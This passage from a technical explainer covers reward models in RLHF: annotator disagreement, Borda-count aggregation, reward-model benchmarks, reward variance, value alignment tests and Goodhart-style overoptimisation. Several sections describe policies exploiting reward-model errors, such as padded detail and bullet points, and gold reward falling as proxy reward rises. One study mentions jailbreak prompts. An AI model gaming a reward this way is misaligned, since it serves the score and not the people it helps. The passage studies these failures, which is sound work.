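Annotators can each be consistent and still disagree with one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had compared the same pairs of responses. After setting aside ties and pairs with only slight preferences, they found disagreement about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then examined samples of these by hand. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. (A disagreement could have several causes.)

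Reward models tend to hide disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on annotators' combined scores to predict a score from 1 to 5 for each response. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed which was better, and by 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite ones. A policy trained on this reward model would learn to favor one response almost as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree.

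Taking the majority's side can be costly. Suppose option A is a route with a tight connection and option B is a later, slower train. Compared with B, A is worth 1 point more to the 60% of travellers who have only hand luggage. The other 40% have heavy bags and would miss the connection, so A is worth 10 points less to them. On average, A is worse by

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4.$$

But 60% of travellers choose A, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores A higher than B, and at a low $\beta$ the trained policy will recommend A almost every time. The same would happen if the people with heavy bags lost only 0.1 points, in which case A would be better on average by 0.56. The votes are identical in both cases, so no amount of pairwise data can show which one is true.

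### The voting rule inside a reward model

In this example luggage is a hidden context, meaning something that affects people's answers but that the reward model doesn't see. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options as a voting rule called the Borda count does. An option's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the others. With $n$ options,

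$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up for comparison.

Adding an option can change the winner because each option's count depends on all its rivals. Suppose we add option C, the same later train as B but with a worse seat. Travellers with hand luggage rank the options A, B, C, while those with heavy bags rank them B, C, A.

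| Option | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tight connection | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B: later train | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C: later train, worse seat | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

B now has the highest score only because the developers included C in the comparisons. Most travellers still prefer A to B, and C is nobody's first choice. B's high score happens to suit the people with heavy bags.

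The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If everyone with hand luggage claims to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.40 and C's rises to 0.50, so A wins again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's deviations from each option's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, as ordinary random error might. The two rankings can differ when some people have far more at stake in one option than in the others, as travellers with heavy bags do with the tight connection. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

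### Three ways to handle disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion applied. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful responses. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. In the travel example, such a model could flag the tight connection as contested, but votes alone still wouldn't be enough to work out the −3.4.

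Personal models avoid the conflict when different people can be given different options. An assistant that knows who has heavy bags can recommend A to one group and B to the other. This gains 0.6 points on average over giving everyone B, and makes nobody worse off. But a chatbot's developers must still set some behaviour for everyone, such as which requests it refuses.

For shared decisions, developers can choose a voting rule openly instead of getting the Borda count by default. They might pick the option with the highest average rating, the one that most people rank first, or the one that leaves the worst-off person best off. Kirk and colleagues compared language models by average rating and by how often participants chose them. The US participants' most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside others. The results also depend on who votes. When 100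 white participants chose the model instead of 100 representative participants, average ratings tended to be higher across the US sample but lower among non-white participants.

A rule based on averages requires a measure of how much people care, which ratings can provide but votes can't. But PRISM participants gave the same greeting ratings of 10, 50 and 100. Averaging also assumes that one person's points are equivalent to another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

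### Matching the remedy to the cause

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Even systematic variation may not be worth learning. Suppose developers ask annotators which itinerary is "more convenient". Half take this to mean fewer changes and pick a direct five-hour coach. The other half take it to mean less time and pick a three-hour train with one change. All of them would take the train if they were booking for themselves.

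A personal model would learn each annotator's interpretation of the question's wording as a preference, and would keep offering the coach to half of the people who want the train. Pooling the answers would make the two options look equally good. The developers should instead ask, "Which would you book for yourself?" If everyone now picks the train, the original question caused the disagreement. If half still pick the coach because they hate changing trains, the annotators' values differ, and personal models would help.

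Ambiguous requests contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements between annotators that Zhang and colleagues examined. A user who asks for "a cheap way to Lisbon" may or may not be counting the cost of a hotel on the way. The assistant should ask, since the same user may mean something different next time.

Repeating questions won't catch a misreading that an annotator applies consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria, but only for the most thorough and expensive of their three levels of checking.

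## Testing a reward model before it is used

Even if the annotators understood the question and the developers repeated enough items to trust the answers, the developers still have to check what the reward model learned from those answers. The usual test is accuracy on held-out pairs. The developers set some comparisons aside before training, then count how often the trained model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. Random guessing would score about 50%. If the annotator picked the train over the coach, the model counts as correct if it scores the train higher, whether by 0.01 or by 10.

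Testing candidate reward models directly takes far less computation than training a chatbot against each one and comparing the results. But this only helps if the test identifies the reward model that would produce the best chatbot.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first public benchmark and leaderboard for reward models, with pairs of preferred and rejected answers about chat, reasoning and safety. Some of the rejected answers came from smaller language models (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Personalized RewardBench*), so a reward model could get those pairs right just by noticing weaker writing. RM-Bench (2024) made this shortcut harder to use. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes it as a test of whether reward models notice small changes in content without being swayed by style. Such a pair might contrast a plain, correct itinerary with a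 well-formatted one that has the wrong departure time.

PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations, also 2024) tested whether such scores predict the results of training. It trained language models with DPO and compared how they turned out with the reward models' scores. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while in reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new ones. RewardBench 2 (2025) responded to rising scores and to the risk that models had already seen the test. It uses new prompts written by people, and most items offer one good response and three worse ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%.

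The table gives the best scores from three papers published in 2026, all of which predate the strongest models of late 2026.

| Test | Published | Best score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | February 2026 | 93.4% | 50% |
| HelpSteer3 (human comparisons) | February 2026 | 79.9% | 50% |
| PPE, human preferences | February 2026 | 69.8% | 50% |
| Personalized RewardBench, best subject area | April 2026 | 75.9% | 50% |
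| RMGAP, pairs | May 2026 | 70.0% | 50% |
| RMGAP, best of four | May 2026 | 49.3% | 25% |

The RewardBench 2 figure overstates how well the judge would do on the original four-way choice, because Lai and colleagues split each item into three separate pairs. A judge that gets 93.4% of pairs right would pick the best of four about 81% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The PPE score may understate a judge's ability, since nobody can predict noisy human votes perfectly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.7% on PPE, well below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the two did about equally well on the other tests.

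For each of the 1,097 requests in Zhou and Li's test, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then four versions of the request, each of which made a different response the right one. In an item about armed robbery, a terse legal definition suits one version, and a chatty explanation suits another that mentions a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that simply scores formal answers higher can't do well. Zhou and Li conclude that a reward model that is accurate on pairs may still be poor at choosing the best of four responses. The drop from 70% to 49% supports this, but the eleven models in their main results rank in exactly the same order on both measures, so using either one to choose a model would give the same result.

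### Similar scores, different chatbots

A benchmark has predictive validity if the reward models that score highest on it are also the best ones to train with. *R-Align* compares two language models that write out their reasoning before judging, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks (87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, for instance). Lai and colleagues then trained the same smaller model against each of them, and the reward climbed steadily in both runs. The trained model also kept improving on tests of science, coding, conversation and following instructions when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but its average on those tests collapsed when RRM-32B was.

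The judges' written reasons suggest why. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the better of two replies is the kinder one. The judge picks that reply, but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained against such a judge can learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check the judges' reasons against reference explanations. When the verdict was correct, RRM-32B's reasons failed this check 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

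Across the seven judges used in training, accuracy correlated only weakly with the policy's later performance, at 0.22 to 0.38 (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). The share of verdicts that were both correct and correctly explained correlated much more strongly, at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of the weakness in accuracy's correlation comes from the collapse with RRM-32B. Recalculating from the published scores without that judge gives 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy therefore ranked the other six judges fairly well but did not predict the collapse.

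Six or seven judges is a small sample, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had the fewest bad reasons of any model, also wrote the reference explanations and did the marking. Still, the measure led to a remedy that worked. When Lai and colleagues rewarded a judge for correct verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. Rewarding the judge only when both the verdict and the reasons were right cut that share to 29%, and the policy trained against this judge was the best in the study.

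*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of markedly different quality. Lai and colleagues report that the developers of RewardBench 2 found its scores often failed to predict the results of RLHF, but did predict the results of best-of-n selection. In best-of-n selection, an unchanged policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one.

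Ma and colleagues wanted a benchmark that predicts both for reward models that have to suit individual users. They took questions from users whose particular needs were on record, and had a language model write one response that met those needs and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the responses that avoided the needs 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's needs. Most of the reward models they tested were given no information about the user, because adding the user's history made standard models less accurate. Their scores of 60% to 75% therefore come partly from overlap between what the user wanted and what most people want.

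They next used each of six reward models to select the best of 16 responses and to train a small policy with PPO. The table shows how well each benchmark's ranking of the reward models matched their ranking by these results.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, best of 16 | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Chatbot Arena | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Personalized PRISM | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |

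Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, which is too generous. With six models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 about one time in four. The narrow margins of error they report are for each model's accuracy, and testing more questions doesn't make up for having only six models. The comparison also favoured the new benchmark, because the researchers measured the results on its own questions. Both older benchmarks are sets of personalised comparisons, so the table doesn't show how the original RewardBench would have done.

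### A perfect ranking can train a policy slowly

Noise and bad reasons aren't the only explanations for the weak link. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a reward model with 100% accuracy can be nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. How fast the policy learns depends on how far apart they are, for the responses that the policy actually gives. The relevant quantity is the reward variance,

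$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x, y) - \bar{r}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average score on prompt $x$.

Suppose the travel assistant recommends the train, the coach and the flight about a third of the time each, and very rarely books a ticket to Lisbon, Ohio. The true ranking, from best to worst, is train, coach, flight, Ohio. Two reward models each give scores that span the full range from −1 to 1.

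| | Train | Coach | Flight | Ohio | Accuracy on pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1.00 | 100% | 0.00007 |
| Model B | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 67% | 0.67 |

In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each response, an update raises that number in proportion to

$$\pi(y) \times \left(r(y) - \bar{r}\right).$$

For the train, this is ⅓ × 0.01 under model A and ⅓ × 1 under model B. Model B ranks a third of the pairs wrongly, including putting Ohio above the coach, but at first it pushes the policy towards the train 100 times as hard as model A does. Almost all of model A's range comes from a mistake that the assistant hardly ever makes.

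Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by 10. They also prove that the best reward model for one policy can be the worst for another. For example, an assistant that often booked tickets to Ohio would learn a lot from model A.

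To test this, they let a large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several others. One of these was an artificial model that ranked everything perfectly but with its scores squeezed together. It raised the true reward much more slowly than reward models with accuracies of around 60% to 75%. Some of the inaccurate models even beat training on the true reward itself for the first couple of passes through the prompts. The gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. (The negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. The artificial model had perfect accuracy and was built to be slow.)

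Accuracy matters more over longer training because inaccurate reward models are more prone to overoptimisation. Best-of-n selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice there. This may be why RewardBench 2 predicted performance in best-of-n selection better than performance after RLHF.

This may affect some training algorithms less. Group Relative Policy Optimization divides each response's advantage by the spread of scores within its group (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*), which should cancel much of model A's handicap. Razin and colleagues ran experiments with this algorithm, but their purpose was to check that different policies need different reward models.

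Experiments by Razin and colleagues also show that the source of the test pairs matters. One of their reward models, which had learned only from other models' responses, scored 76% on pairs of such responses but 59% on pairs from the policy it was about to train. Another, which had learned only from the policy's own responses, scored 63% and 66% respectively. The first would score higher on a public benchmark. But they found that reward models that were accurate on other models' text and poor on the policy's own were bad at training and tended to be exploited.

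Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes even help. Suppose the assistant recommends the flight 69% of the time, the coach 30% and the train 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average reward is 0.16. By the formula above, the coach gets a push of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 and the train only 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008, so the policy shifts toward the coach, a mediocre option, and can keep recommending it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the coach a 0, only the train would get a positive push. Other mistakes hardly matter, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never gives.

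Shang and colleagues used this analysis to weight each ranking error by how much it would hurt training. Across several language model families, the weighted accuracy usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did. The correlation could still be weak. Each score also applies to only one reward model with one starting policy, so it can't go on a general leaderboard.

### Reading what a reward model values

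Developers can also look at what a reward model likes. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this exhaustively for very short answers. They put the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten reward models from the upper part of the RewardBench leaderboard. Then they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. (A token is a word or a fragment of one. The Llama models have about 128,000 and the Gemma models about 256,000.)

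Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and murderers and slurs at the bottom. The one built on Meta's Llama ranked "freedom" first and had mostly scraps of computer code at the bottom. Both also ranked ordinary words for some minority groups, including "homosexuals", near the bottom, probably because these words appear mostly in the rejected half of training pairs about harmful content.

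The models' scores also depended on things that shouldn't matter. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. This happened in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. When they asked for the worst thing ever, the ranking wasn't simply the earlier one reversed, and "sonder" scored well again. The models had good benchmark scores, which wouldn't reveal any of these problems.

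One developer had trained both the "love" model and the "freedom" model on the same preference data, so the contrast probably came from the language models they were built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. It extended the test to 54 questions, half about good things and half about bad ones, and used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). On the positive questions, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as it should if the models differ in what they value.

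The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium effect. It was clearer at the top of the rankings, where it matters most for training. On average, five of the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

As a control, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two was there from the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then held steady. Llama and Gemma showed the same difference before any reward training, in the probabilities they assigned to the words.

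More training data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, which mostly disappeared at about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. A large gap also remained in another group's models after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model. One-word answers show only a small part of a reward model's behavior, and Christian and colleagues didn't measure how much the difference changes a finished chatbot's advice. But the result fits the mathematics of identifiability. Many reward functions are consistent with the same comparisons, so other factors must determine which one the network learns. Here, one factor was the text that another company had used to train its language model.

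Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured how features of full conversations affect a reward model's score in *SEAL*. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in a dataset of 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features that a reward model might learn to reward by accident. They then used regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same, and called this the feature imprint.

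The researchers compared a small open reward model before and after training on the dataset. Before training, harmlessness was associated with a score 0.85 points lower. Afterward, it was associated with a score 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The figure for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the model still favored eloquent responses, but less strongly. These are estimates of association, and they depend on how GPT-4 Turbo judged harmlessness and eloquence.

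Even on its training pairs, the reward model scored the rejected text higher 26% of the time, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. For 8% of pairs, the model agreed with the human choice before training but disagreed afterwards. Much of this disagreement may be due to wrong labels. Where the model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with that choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the model had agreed both times. When Revel and colleagues rewrote texts to sound more positive, the model disagreed with people more often.

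### A short exam with an answer key

All these tests are samples, and a reward model that passes can still be wrong about the next pair. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for something stronger, a kind of driving test with a few questions that a robot can pass only if it is aligned. They define alignment in terms of regret. A policy $\pi$ is $\epsilon$-aligned with a person whose true reward function is $R$ if

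$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \leq \epsilon \quad \text{in every state } s,$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the best return available from $s$ and $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ is the return that the policy gets. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the policy loses nothing, wherever it starts. The robot's reward function doesn't have to equal the person's, as long as it always leads to behaviour that is best for the person.

The traveller's original choice of coach, train or flight illustrates the test. The traveller values an hour at €20, which makes the train the best option. An assistant that prefers the train to the coach must value an hour at more than €15, and one that prefers the train to the flight must value it at less than €45. These two answers are enough to prove that the assistant will book the train, so nobody needs to find out the exact value it uses or ask it to compare the coach with the flight.

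For every state, the general method produces an inequality for each pairing of a best action with a worse one, then removes every inequality that follows from the others. In a small grid world with a goal, land and water, this left two questions. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering on land, and the other checks that it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

The guarantee assumes that the robot acts to maximise its own reward function, that its answers reflect that function, and that the function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows and shares, such as price and hours. If the tester can only watch which action the robot takes in each state, no exam can prove exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time. The proof also covers only one environment, so an assistant that passes the exam on these three tickets may still choose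 wrongly between two other trips. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can cover every environment with the same states and reward function, but each question is then an entire environment that the tester has built, and the answer is the robot's whole policy in it.

The exam's biggest requirement is an answer key. The two questions about tickets work because we know that an hour is worth €20 to this traveller, which makes the train the right answer to both. A tester who has only a feeling for what they want must first answer a series of comparisons. An algorithm then uses those answers to estimate their reward function and write the exam, which checks the robot against that estimate, including any errors in it. In a driving simulation with an artificial person whose reward function was known, the best exams separated aligned from misaligned reward functions without error, and one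 of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's answers, the exam was right 72% of the time.

The method is better suited to people who have already decided what they want. A company with a fixed travel policy that specifies exactly how staff should trade money against time could write the exam once and give it to every new version of the assistant. For an ordinary traveller, Brown and colleagues offer no way to avoid having to find out what an hour is worth.

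## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model

A benchmark score measures a reward model's accuracy on the responses in the benchmark. When developers then train a policy against the reward model, the policy shifts towards whatever responses score highest, including ones that no test has sampled. Among responses of similar quality, the highest scores go to those the reward model overrates, so training also selects for the reward model's mistakes.

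Choosing the output with the highest score favours outputs that the reward model overrates, even when the model is right on average. Suppose the true quality of the travel assistant's itineraries follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model adds an independent random error of the same size. The reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and its average error on a random itinerary is zero. But if the assistant writes 100 itineraries and books the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 points above average, of which only about 1.8 points will be better quality and the rest will be error.

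The user still gains in this example because the errors are unrelated to the itineraries' content. A systematic error can do more damage. Suppose the more detailed itinerary was nearly always the better one in the training data, so the reward model learned to reward detail. Optimising a policy against this model may then produce an assistant that sends many pages of detail to someone who asked only for a train time.

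The economist Charles Goodhart observed, when writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A reward model's score is a fair measure of ordinary responses, because the good ones usually have the features it rewards. Once the score is the target, training also finds responses that have those features but aren't good. Overoptimisation is the stage at which responses get worse by the true standard as their reward model score rises.

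### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a huge number of judgements, because researchers would need new ones at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

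They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, with the proxy picking from $n$ responses. Best-of-n changes which responses come out, and its KL divergence from the original policy is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

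$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, $a$ is how quickly optimisation pays off at first, and $b$ is how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-n gives these results:

| Samples ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | True reward gained |
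|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Nobody is likely to sample 24 million itineraries, but reinforcement learning can cover large distances by moving the policy a little at every step. It also needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again. A limit of 10 nats therefore has a different effect on the gold score under each method.

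Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but they tested the one for best-of-n on new data. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and more data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

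They also proved that random error, like that in the itinerary example, can't make the gold score fall, only make it rise more slowly than the proxy score. They think the gold score falls mainly because of responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as the forty-page dossier.

The biggest limitation of the experiment is that the gold model doesn't make the errors human annotators make when they are tired, misread a question or are swayed by flattery. Any gap between annotators' answers and what people want adds to the overoptimisation that the experiment measured.

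### How much does more data help?

The 2022 experiments produced no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. There is a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given request with probability $p$. The developers have $M$ comparisons, which they chose without knowing the request, and a KL budget of $K$. However they use the data, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

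$$\Delta \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The term with $M$ comes from counting the responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the request. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can't do better than picking the best of those $2pM$. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above average, which grows very slowly with $m$.

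Suppose $p$ is 0.01. With 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is $\ln 2{,}001 = 7.6$ and the ceiling is $3.90\sigma$. With a million, the logarithm is 9.9 and the ceiling is $4.45\sigma$, so ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 14%. The logarithm is also a guide to the size of the KL budget. With 100,000 comparisons, a budget above about 7.6 nats can't raise the ceiling, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

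Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold score each reached on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for $M$ and 80% for $\sqrt{M}$. The results show that returns diminish steeply, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$, which explained 99.0%.

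The experiment increased the amount of data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

The model behind the bound also assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed. Real rewards aren't independent, since learning that someone hates night coaches is evidence about every other night coach. The actual gold scores weren't quite normally distributed either, but the formula still fitted. Nobody has measured $p$, which represents how well comparisons carry over between requests. The same tenfold increase in data would raise the ceiling by 9% at $p = 1$ and by 32% at $p = 0.0001$. The bound is a ceiling that levels off as $K$ grows, and it doesn't predict how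 far below it a policy trained on a flawed proxy will fall.

### Why true reward turns downwards

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the turning point geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in this space.

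Training pushes the point in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° from the proxy's, both rewards rise at first. But once the point reaches a face of the solid, it can only slide along that face, which may lower the true reward even while the proxy keeps rising.

In a simplified example, the travel assistant has €60 to spend on two kinds of improvement to a trip. Each hour saved costs €20, and each one-level seat upgrade costs €10. The reward model gives one point for each hour saved and one for each upgrade, but the traveller values an upgrade at only 0.2 points.

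| Stage of training | Hours saved | Upgrades | Reward model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget runs out | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| End | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |

At first the assistant can buy more hours and more upgrades. Once the money runs out, it can raise its reward model score only by giving up an hour for two upgrades. Each such trade raises the score by one point but leaves the traveller 0.6 worse off.

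Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, training should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times |R_{\text{proxy}}|,$$

where $|R_{\text{proxy}}|$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example the angle is 34° and the threshold is 0.78. The assistant gains 1.41 points per unit of distance until the budget runs out and 0.45 afterwards, so the rule stops training at exactly the right place.

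The rule is cautious because it stops optimisation as soon as reward could start to fall under any reward function within the angle. Another traveller might value an upgrade at 1 point and an hour at 0.2. Their reward function is also 34° from the proxy, but stopping early leaves them with 2.4 points instead of a possible 6. In experiments on small artificial environments, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

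The rule also requires an upper limit on how wrong the reward model is, which validation is supposed to find. If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive expert judgements. Developers could also use such judgements to check the policy directly during training, and stop when the results get worse.

### Reward functions that can't train a second policy

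When the policy and the reward model learn together, as in the backflip experiment, developers may take the policy's good behaviour as evidence that the reward model is right. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this inference by freezing learned reward functions and using each one to train a new policy from scratch. They used a simulated running robot and generated the comparisons from a known reward function, so they could score both the original policy and the new one.

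They varied how much the first policy practised between rounds of comparisons, without changing the number of comparisons. More practice made the first policy better and the second one worse. Their explanation is that after a lot of practice, nearly all the comparisons are between good runs, so the reward function learns little about the clumsy movements that a new policy starts with. Similarly, if an assistant already books sensible trains, its annotators may never see a ticket to Lisbon, Ohio, and the reward model may never learn to score one low.

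In a simpler test, an agent earned reward for staying inside one of two rooms. The first policy rarely left, so the comparisons contained little about the other room, and the reward network sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. Some new policies headed for those places and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward networks removed the failures, because the networks gave accidental high scores to different places.

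These are toy tasks, and extra training didn't make the failures significantly worse in the two-room test. Still, the failures weaken the case for inferring that a reward function is good because a policy trained on it is good. This matters to developers who train a new chatbot against an existing reward model.

### KL limits, ensembles and pessimism

The KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, is the usual protection. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked like early stopping. Runs with a penalty halted sooner, but at any given KL their gold scores were no better than those of runs without one. (They warn that this may depend on their training settings.)

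How much an error matters depends on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under the best policy for the penalised objective, an error in a response's reward multiplies its relative probability by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$. If the reward model overrates an itinerary by 0.1 points, this factor is 1.1 when $\beta$ is 1 and 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.05.

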